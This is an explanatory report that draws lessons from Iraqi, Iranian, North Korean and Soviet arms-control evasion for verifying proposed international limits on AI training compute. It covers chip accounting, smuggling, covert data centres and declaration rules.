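# Lessons from Iraqi, Iranian, North Korean and Soviet treaty evasion for verifying limits on AI compute

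## How agreements are verified, and what a limit on AI compute would check

Since the early 1960s, governments have signed arms control agreements that commit them to give up certain weapons or hold them below a fixed number. These agreements cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the missiles and bombers that deliver nuclear ones. Iraq, Iran and North Korea carried out nuclear work without making the reports their agreements required, and the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons after signing a ban on them. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, and many of its hardest lessons come from these four states.

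Several research groups now propose agreements that would limit the computing power, or compute, that anyone may use to build the most capable AI systems. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, so the groups have no violations of one to study and must rely on evidence of cheating on earlier treaties.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most verification starts with a declaration, a state's own formal list of the sites, materials or equipment that an agreement covers. Inspectors then visit the listed places to check whether the list is true. Much of their work is simple, such as counting items, measuring missiles with a tape measure, and tipping cans of nuclear material to feel their weight. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the stored items between visits. An undeclared site is a facility that the agreement required a state to list but the state left out, and inspectors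 who visit only listed sites will not see it.

A false list can still help inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that reporting duties force a cheating state to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove than vague ones and easier to get wrong. Syria bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, and told inspectors it was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that inspectors judged was very likely a secret reactor. The hospital explanation looks like a cover story, meaning a false but permitted purpose given for a forbidden site or purchase.

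National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which work without the other side's cooperation. They depend on a signature, an observable trace that distinguishes a forbidden activity from permitted ones. A missile silo has a signature, and a nuclear test produces one in its shock wave, but an ordinary-looking building with forbidden work inside may have none.

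Spies, defectors, whistleblowers, and staff who answer an inspector's questions also provide evidence. They can explain what a building is for, which is often unclear from a satellite photograph. But other governments may doubt a defector, or suspect that a rival's intelligence agency forged the document it hands over. A tip therefore usually has to lead to an inspection before other governments believe it.

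### How the main agreements combined it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from ever acquiring them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting, cameras, seals and inspections, together called safeguards, to check whether those other members keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Each state reports what its facilities hold. Inspectors then compare the material that entered a plant with what the plant used and what remains. A gap in this comparison, called a material balance, suggests diversion or an error.

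According to Baker, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of material, which it sets at 8 kg for plutonium, before a state could turn it into a weapon. It therefore inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive kinds, it designs its sampling to have a 90 to 95 percent chance of catching a diversion. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, counts about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

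All that effort went into sites that states had declared. Iraq came close to a bomb by using undeclared sites, and in response governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplement that individual states may adopt. It requires them to report more, such as the manufacture of centrifuges, and gives inspectors access to almost any location. Inspectors can then use environmental sampling, which means wiping surfaces or collecting soil, air or water to find traces of forbidden work. The older agreements already allowed special inspections, which go beyond routine visits and can reach undeclared sites, but the IAEA has rarely invoked them. Even with the Protocol in force, Baker concludes, the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

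The SALT I agreements of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union capped offensive missiles and missile defences. They relied only on national technical means, such as satellites, because the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of missiles, added declarations and visits. Monitors lived beside the other side's missile plants in teams of 30, including a Soviet team in Utah, and checked anything leaving the plants that was large enough to hold a banned missile. The START treaties on long-range weapons also combined declarations, inspections and satellites. Inspectors still visited only declared facilities, and each side used satellites and spies to look for secret ones.

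The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a standing inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declare their stocks and the relevant parts of their chemical industry. Any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host may ask for managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has nothing comparable. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), that convention's members consult one another and share information voluntarily, with no formal process for inspections, and it took defectors to expose the Soviet programme.

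Baker's tally for nuclear agreements is fairly encouraging. The strongest systems (safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the INF and START inspections, and the worldwide sensor network that detects nuclear tests) have no known major failure. The weaker safeguards used before the Protocol repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. But the strongest systems have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the tally can't include violations that nobody noticed.

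### Checking an industry and checking an arsenal

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that writers on AI often conflate two activities when they borrow from nuclear history. The IAEA checks civilian industry inside a state to determine whether a nuclear energy programme is only that. Arms control between rivals covers weapons that both sides admit to having, and its verification checks whether each side keeps to the negotiated limits. This verification has no standard form. The INF Treaty stationed foreign inspectors at factory gates, while the test-ban network works entirely from a distance. Panda and McKeon write that politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology in both fields.

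A limit on AI compute would resemble both IAEA safeguards and US-Soviet arms control. Its inspectors would visit commercial data centres doing mostly lawful work, much as the IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites. But the parties that matter most would be the United States and China, and each would probably insist on carrying out its own inspections, as the superpowers did under the INF Treaty. The Iraqi, Iranian and North Korean cases are therefore better guides to inspecting a dual-use industry, and the Soviet cases to dealing with a country of equal power. The two models also differ in their remedies. The IAEA refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

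### Why the proposals count chips

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The model starts as a set of numbers, hundreds of billions or more in the largest systems, and the run adjusts them repeatedly, using large amounts of data, until the model's outputs become useful. Engineers measure this computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. An AI chip is a processor for training and running these models. Engineers usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100 and state their combined computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same power.

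Developers need so many chips because a single chip would take too long to complete a large training run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and delivers perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one chip about 80 years, or a thousand chips about a month. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 chips more than nine months.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reserve the term "large-scale" for work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. They propose accounting for chips rather than electricity or algorithms, which have broader uses. Chip production also depends on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the fast memory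 they need, and that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines for the finest circuits. Nuclear inspectors benefit from a similar bottleneck, since obtaining weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step towards a bomb. Those materials also emit radiation, which makes them easier to trace than chips.

Drafters can base a rule on the chip count by setting a compute threshold, which Koopmanschap and Barten define as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible, so that verifiers must check everything larger. The threshold can be the total FLOP of one training run or the speed of a group of chips, in FLOP per second.

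### The thresholds on offer

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans. Koopmanschap and Barten compare its limits with those of other proposals, including *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

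| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100-equivalents in one place |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

Checking these limits would require very different work from a verifier. A speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second takes roughly 100,000 H100s, which need an industrial site and a large power supply. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the arithmetic above, sixteen chips would need five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP but less than three weeks for one of 10²². The chip limit thus makes a forbidden run impractical, but small runs that would need approval under the draft could still go unmonitored.

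Scher and colleagues deliberately chose low thresholds because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous. Their ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A higher threshold would not stay adequate for long, because on the historical trend they cite, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

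Governments are far from agreeing to any of these figures, and according to the draft, the political will is missing. Washington and Beijing have agreed only to much lighter measures. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs. In November, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, though neither side explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (Xinhua, 2026) mentions no limit on compute.

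*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, describes verification mechanisms that are at different stages of development and still need research and testing.

### Three jobs for a verifier, and the tricks against them

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, preventing new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden.

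To keep monitored chips from being misused, verifiers need to know what declared data centres compute. On-site inspectors, cameras, and meters on power and network traffic would help, and verifiers could rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it gives the declared result. If doubts remain, the power can be cut. To keep new chips from being diverted, verifiers would track each one from the factory until it is installed in a monitored building. If that failed, the parties could halt production.

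Finding hidden chips has no such last resort, because nobody can switch off a machine without knowing where it is. These hidden chips, known as covert compute, are AI chips that a party to an agreement operates without declaring them. If new chips were tracked perfectly, the search would be needed only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless expect this to be the first verification task to become unmanageable as thresholds fall, because a small facility looks like any other building. The eight proposals they surveyed focus more on monitoring declared chips.

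That imbalance would matter because, as Baker and colleagues observe, a state intent on cheating will try to get past whichever check is least likely to catch it, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest check.

Most of the historical evasions aimed to defeat the search for hidden things. North Korea understated its plutonium in its opening declaration, and Iraq gave a false account of its imports of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria. Iraq, Iran and North Korea all built undeclared sites. Soviet forces concealed missile work from American satellites. In each case, the AI counterpart is an undeclared stock of chips or an undeclared building full of them.

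The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a black market that sold centrifuge technology through front companies in several countries. It defeated controls on new equipment, and chip smuggling would likewise defeat the tracking of new chips.

Two Soviet cases are relevant to monitoring known sites. American satellites could clearly see the large radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the dispute was over the Soviet claim that it tracked objects in space. Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, hid weapons work among legitimate research. A declared data centre would be using the same method if it hid a forbidden training run among its ordinary customers' work.

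Obstruction can disrupt several verification jobs. A state that delays inspectors at the gate or expels them can stop them from monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones, or confirming suspicions about a hidden site. Obstruction also lengthens the detection lag, the time from the start of a forbidden programme to when outsiders have convincing evidence of it.

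## Checking the opening declaration: North Korean plutonium and Iraqi growth media

Inspectors cannot tell whether a state's opening declaration is complete by visiting only the sites it lists. They need a second record that should match the declaration and that the state cannot easily alter. The IAEA found one in North Korea's nuclear waste, and UN inspectors found one in Iraq's imports. For AI chips, the best candidate is the manufacturers' sales records.

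### North Korea's plutonium, 1992–93

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and installations. The list included a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, designed to dissolve used reactor fuel and extract its plutonium. North Korea said it had run the plant only once, in 1990, on damaged fuel rods from a small reactor, and had obtained a small amount of plutonium.

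Officials gave Hans Blix, then the head of the IAEA, a surprising account of how they had learned to do this. They said they had separated a few grams in an experiment in 1975–77 and had then gone straight to building the large plant, without a pilot plant. Blix repeated this account to the UN Security Council in April 1993, in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993).

Inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the waste. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of slightly different weight, and the mixture depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Reprocessing removes americium, but one plutonium isotope slowly turns into it, so the americium in a sample indicates when the plutonium was separated. The waste retains traces of the plutonium, so product and waste from a single run should match.

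North Korea's plutonium and waste samples did not match. Blix compared them to two gloves from different pairs, each missing its mate. The waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium pointed to waste that inspectors had not seen. The analyses also suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in several runs instead of one.

This was strong evidence that the declaration was wrong, but the IAEA could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The missing waste would help it estimate the amount, and waste is hard to hide. According to Blix, a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, while separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Separating enough for one bomb, which the IAEA puts at 8 kg, would therefore leave about 1,600 cubic metres, more than half the volume of an Olympic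 swimming pool.

Two places at Yongbyon looked like waste stores. In September 1992, North Korea let IAEA officials into one of them, a building that seemed to have a single storey and held military equipment. Satellite photographs taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. At the other place, photographs from that autumn showed earth covering a site with the layout of a waste store, very similar to that of a site the IAEA knew near Baghdad. Someone had removed the road to it and planted trees and shrubs.

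The IAEA first asked for an informal visit to take samples, hoping that North Korea would find this easier to accept than a special inspection. The agency had never carried out a special inspection at an undeclared site. After ten weeks without agreement, Blix formally requested one on 9 February 1993.

North Korea refused. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA had used information from a third party. The agency replied that a military label did not exempt a site, and it offered to discuss ways to protect legitimate secrets. It added that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what others had told it about the sites. This answer was stronger than one based on the photographs alone. Inspectors under an AI agreement would face the same objection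 to tips from American or Chinese intelligence, and would be better placed to answer it if they had already found a discrepancy themselves.

In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April, the IAEA's Board of Governors found it in non-compliance. The Board concluded only that the agency could not verify that North Korea had not diverted plutonium to weapons.

Measurements on selected fuel rods still inside the reactor would also have revealed its operating history. But in May 1994 North Korea was unloading the rods. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that within days the IAEA would lose the chance to select and secure the right rods, and with it the ability to verify how much plutonium the reactor had produced.

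### Iraq's growth media, 1991–95

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq did so. Iraq denied ever having a biological weapons programme. It admitted only to basic military research by ten people, which it said had ended in 1990 after producing ten papers.

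UNSCOM disproved this largely by looking at what Iraq had bought. In 1988, a state import office ordered nearly 39 tonnes of bacterial growth media, which Iraq said were for diagnosing infections in hospital laboratories. An April 1995 report (United Nations, 1995) explains why the inspectors did not believe this.

By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg of such media a year. At that rate, 39 tonnes would last almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five years. The media came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, while hospitals normally get packages of a kilogram or less because the contents spoil quickly once opened. The order also left out the types that hospitals use most.

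Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had information that Iraq bought more media in 1989 and 1990. The health ministry had also kept making its usual small purchases through its own import office. It bought a few kilograms of two types only months after the other office had bought more than two tonnes of the same two types.

Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of growth media still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said that it had sent the missing media to provincial hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed it after the war along with all the paperwork. By this account, Iraq had sent none to areas without riots, such as Baghdad, and had not resupplied the hospitals that lost their stock, although it had plenty left. Iraq handed over delivery documents and later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

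The inspectors also had doubts about a large plant at Al Hakam. According to the United Nations (2003), Iraq had declared it in 1991–92 as a factory for single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes, with no past role in biological warfare. But its original design included expensive features for handling infectious material, such as fine filters on the air entering and leaving the animal house. Iraq had built the plant in great secrecy and never let a foreign contractor visit. It said the plant was meant to be one of the world's largest of its kind, but could not produce any public announcement of it. Iraq had also falsified the certificate telling a supplier where one of the plant's fermenters would go. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of the laboratory building, Iraq said this page of the plans was lost.

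Iraq said the filters were there to stop animal diseases from spreading, and details like these can be disputed one by one. The growth media were harder to explain away, because no plausible error in hospital records could account for an order of 39 tonnes when the need was 200 kg.

UNSCOM had 16 cameras running at Al Hakam by the spring of 1995, but they could record only what the plant was doing at the time. Several people later told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that the plant's civilian work in the 1990s was a cover for keeping its equipment.

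On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. It was under pressure both from the evidence and from sanctions, which it wanted the Security Council to lift. The deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had offered to address the biological question if sanctions seemed likely to be lifted. The admission was incomplete, since Iraq still denied putting the agents into weapons.

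UNSCOM's experts also strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new figures for agent production and media use to account for the missing growth media, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1995). UNSCOM had published the size of the gap in April, so Iraq knew what total it had to reach. If inspectors keep part of their own tally private, they can check a revised declaration against that part.

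On 7 August, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, left Baghdad and received asylum in Jordan. Ten days later, before UNSCOM's chairman had met Kamel, Iraq withdrew the biological declaration it had submitted earlier that month. It now admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and said the programme had involved more agents and sites than it had declared. Aziz blamed Kamel for hiding all this from the leadership.

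On 20 August, UNSCOM also obtained a large cache of documents, videotapes and computer disks, which exposed false declarations about other weapons. Iraq had described its work on the nerve agent VX as laboratory experiments that ended in 1988, but UNSCOM now concluded that the work had continued until the end of 1990 and reached industrial scale.

The import figures thus exposed the programme before anyone defected. Inspectors could not learn from them about the bombs and warheads, which Iraq admitted to only when it had to assume that Kamel would talk.

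Even then, the United Nations (1999) reported that UNSCOM could not present a material balance for the biological programme, because neither side of the balance had a firm basis. A former member of the programme later told the Iraq Survey Group that about 550 kg of the "lost" media had gone into making anthrax that Iraq never declared. The group thought it very unlikely that Iraq had kept any of this anthrax until 2003. A discrepancy in a state's declaration can therefore be good evidence of past cheating without reliably indicating what the state still has.

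UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq at any time because Iraq had lost a war. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that succeeded UNSCOM, considers such powers an unlikely model for future inspections. The United States and China would be very unlikely to grant them to each other. Comparing Iraq's imports with what it could plausibly have used required fewer special powers, and this method is also the easiest to apply to chips.

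### The world's chip balance

A chip balance would start with the number of chips manufacturers have sold. Inspectors would subtract the chips they can see and those owners have scrapped, then look for the rest.

The research group Epoch AI has done part of this work from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research could trace much of this remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

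The count of 1.12 million "chips" is probably in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, equates nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents with about a quarter of the compute that China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a similar total of about 1.2 million. An inspector would have to distinguish chips from H100-equivalents, because one chip can have the computing power of several H100s or only a fraction of one. A declaration should therefore list the number of chips of each model and leave the conversion for later.

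Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell you where it is. Epoch separately catalogues large data centres that it can confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, these sites house only 15 percent of the world total.

An error of 1 percent in the total would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents. That many chips could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, in less than five months. A 1 percent error would be alarming in a plutonium account too. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, it would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure.

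But such an error is easier to avoid with chips. Plutonium moves through a reprocessing plant as a liquid in tanks and pipes, and some of it sticks to the equipment. Inspectors have to estimate the amount from volumes and concentrations, and the uncertainty grows with the amount the plant handles. Even an honest operator will usually have a gap to explain. Chips can be counted one by one and can carry serial numbers, so two inspectors who count the same rack should get the same answer. If the count at a declared site is short, either chips are missing or the paperwork is wrong, and inspectors can find out which.

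How accurate the world count must be depends on the threshold. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.5 percent of the world total. A thousand H100s, which could exceed Scher and colleagues' 10²⁴ FLOP limit within about a month, are 0.005 percent.

A state can also falsify a count of solid objects. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had destroyed 89 missiles on its own in 1991. The United Nations later reported that the true number was 83, and that Iraq had inflated the count to conceal that it was making missile engines itself. Data centres regularly discard failed or outdated chips, so an AI agreement would face the same problem when a state claims to have scrapped some. Inspectors could avoid much of this problem by watching the destruction or keeping the remains.

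The weak point is the chips that companies sold before the agreement. Inspectors can follow a new chip from the factory, but for an old one they may know only the first buyer. Resellers and smugglers may have moved it several times since. Epoch AI estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

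Ownership can be unclear even for very large importers. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, studied Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS found a complex network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

A government acting in good faith could still omit some of these chips from its declaration, because owners who got them through smugglers have reason not to report them. Blix told the Security Council that mistakes in opening declarations are common and that the IAEA normally resolves them with the state concerned. An AI agreement would also need to allow corrections, perhaps through a period in which parties could add chips to their lists without penalty. The North Korean case became serious because North Korea could not explain the major discrepancies and would not let inspectors check for themselves.

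### How much China could divert before a deal

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes a deal in which the United States and China put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. A supplement on covert projects estimates that China could hold back between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, a range the forecasters think has an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure.

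The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out the scenario's policies just as competently. It covers only diversion for which the United States lacks unambiguous evidence, though the United States might still strongly suspect it.

The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029. If the deal began then, the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. Even the low end is enough for two clusters of 100,000, so an agreement with a fixed limit of 10²⁷ FLOP could not rely on the opening declaration alone to rule out a forbidden run.

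*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a blog post whose author wrote parts of the scenario, explains why the hidden share might be so small. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The post estimates that they would find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way.

That is far better than Epoch's result, which traced 78 percent to named owners. Governments would have company records and intelligence that Epoch lacks, so a large improvement is plausible, though no one has attempted such a count. Industry growth would also help. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3 percent of the 20.2 million in its count, but would be only 0.3 percent of 200 million. Most of the chips in the 2029 total would be new, so the estimate depends heavily on how well governments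 track chips made between now and then.

Supporters call the deal "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Friedman rejects this description in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, because the parties would still have to trust the baseline declarations of compute, the inspectors and the monitoring hardware, and many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, acknowledges in *Plan A* that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

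The one-year head start is probably the most doubtful assumption. C4ADS traced restricted Nvidia chips reaching China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia as early as 2023, long before any deal was in prospect. A government that expected an agreement could start setting chips aside well over a year in advance, while sales records were still patchy and nobody had the right to inspect.

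## Searching for undeclared sites: Iraq, Iran and North Korea

If sales records leave some chips unaccounted for, inspectors have to look for the buildings that house them. Governments have decades of experience with a similar task, searching for secret uranium enrichment plants. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for a bomb.

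Outsiders missed an entire enrichment method in Iraq, but they found two plants in Iran before either opened. In North Korea, satellite images showed a building but did not reveal the plant built inside it.

### Iraq: a method nobody expected

Iraq's declared nuclear work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors went there twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a member of the team that the agency sent after the Gulf War, reports that these took up little more than a quarter of the site. From 1982, Iraqi physicists were working elsewhere at Tuwaitha to develop electromagnetic separation, which uses very large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used this method for its first bombs and then abandoned it.

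Iraq scaled up the method at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad, and was building a duplicate plant further north at Ash Sharqat. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by former inspectors Davis and Kay, puts the cost of Tarmiya at $2–3 billion. The whole nuclear programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

Outsiders missed Iraq's large electromagnetic separation programme partly because they expected a different method. Most experts thought Iraq would use centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate lighter uranium from heavier, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Electromagnetic separation seemed obsolete, and few people considered how much modern computers and controls might improve it. Iraq's purchases also raised no alarm, because any research laboratory could buy the materials and electronics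 without a special licence. Davis and Kay call the oversight a major intelligence error shared by spy agencies, the IAEA and independent experts.

American forces noticed Tarmiya during the 1991 war, but thought it might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. The site had no air defences or rings of fencing, though inspectors later learned that the surrounding area was closed to civilians. A US plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, which convinced the Americans that the building was important. They then flattened Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, a site with identical-looking buildings.

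The first inspectors reached Tarmiya in May 1991 and found the buildings stripped. Iraq said it had made electrical transformers there. But the main hall, 80 by 120 metres, stood between two buildings packed with transformers, and a substation fed them through underground cables. The substation's capacity was 175 megawatts, more than any transformer factory would need.

An Iraqi engineer fled the country during this visit and described a huge electromagnetic project. Veterans of the American wartime programme then studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya. Meanwhile, reconnaissance images showed that Iraqis had dug up large discs, which were parts of the magnets, near Tuwaitha and driven them away as soon as the first team had left.

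On 28 June, a second team of inspectors arrived without warning at a military camp near Fallujah to look for the equipment, but guards refused to let them in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw trucks leaving by a back exit. Their colleagues drove around the camp and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment.

On 7 July, Iraq admitted to enriching uranium by three methods. Its letter, which Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes, still described the programme as peaceful. Thorne reports that Iraq also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that the IAEA had not known about.

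Several kinds of evidence were necessary. The power supply disproved Iraq's explanation of the plant but did not show its real purpose. The engineer's story did, and the photographs of the convoy made that story very hard to deny.

Tarmiya had produced little by then. Eight separators were running in a hall designed for 70, and Davis and Kay were unsure whether Iraq could have made the full set work. Even so, they estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Hirsch (2004) cites pre-war estimates that this would take at least four or five years.

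### Why inspectors stayed at declared sites

IAEA safeguards covered nuclear material that a state had declared. If a building at Tuwaitha contained no declared material, inspectors had no routine reason to enter it.

Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, argues in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014) that this was a matter of practice, not law. Rockwood points to the model agreement of 1970–71, which gives the agency both the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards apply to all of a state's nuclear material. The drafters rejected one government's proposal to limit inspections to whatever a state reported.

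The IAEA could also have demanded a special inspection in Iraq. Davis and Kay found no record of any treaty member requesting one or offering information to justify one. Such information might not have helped, because the agency's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. Blix later compared the old approach to searching for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

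After Iraq, the IAEA used its existing powers to begin assessing each state's nuclear activities as a whole, instead of judging one facility at a time. Other changes needed new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol of 1997 provided. States that adopt it also report uranium mines, trade in sensitive equipment, and nuclear research that involves no nuclear material. According to Iran Watch's *Is the Additional Protocol Sufficient to Verify Iran’s Nuclear Program?*, inspectors can visit the places on this longer list, usually with at least 24 hours' notice, and have limited access to undeclared ones.

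A state that hides a plant can also leave it off the longer list. But Rockwood argues for the Protocol on the grounds that it makes wider access routine. Under the older agreements, an inspector who wanted to see an undeclared building had to ask for a special inspection, which amounted to an accusation.

Even with these powers, the IAEA is slow to conclude that a state is hiding nothing. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards also had the Protocol, and the IAEA concluded for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. According to the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), the number was still 75 in 2026, with evaluations under way for another 63. Parties to an AI agreement who had stopped their own training runs would probably want an answer much sooner.

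### Iran: two plants found during construction

In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building a secret nuclear site near Natanz. It turned out to be a large enrichment plant with underground halls. IAEA inspectors first saw it in February 2003, and swipe samples from Iranian sites later gave them further reason to question Iran's declarations.

Iran argued that it had not yet been required to declare Natanz. Under the original version of a rule called Code 3.1, a state did not have to give the IAEA the design of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency had tightened the rule in the 1990s so that states would report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted the stricter version in 2003, then announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old one. The IAEA replied that a state could not change the arrangement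 on its own.

This dispute mattered in September 2009, when Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence agencies already knew about it. Because Fordow had no nuclear material yet, the declaration was on time under Iran's reading of the rules but late under the IAEA's.

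An AI agreement would also need to settle in advance when the duty to declare a data centre begins. If owners must declare a data centre only when its chips arrive, a half-built one that satellites find is not a violation, and its owner can promise to declare it later. If the duty begins when the owner decides to build, any large site under construction and missing from the list is already evidence of cheating.

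Fordow's size also drew suspicion. Iran Watch reports that Iran built it for about 3,000 centrifuges, which need roughly 3,000 square metres, about the area of two ice hockey rinks. With the machines Iran had then, a plant of that size would have taken decades to produce one year's fuel for a large power reactor. President Obama said the plant's size and configuration did not fit a peaceful programme.

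The military explanation had problems as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* (2010) argued that the plant alone was poorly suited to either a commercial or a military role, too small to back up Natanz, and made sense only if Iran meant to add capacity, either with better centrifuges or at further sites. Fordow's odd size was therefore a good reason to keep searching, though it could not establish what Iran intended.

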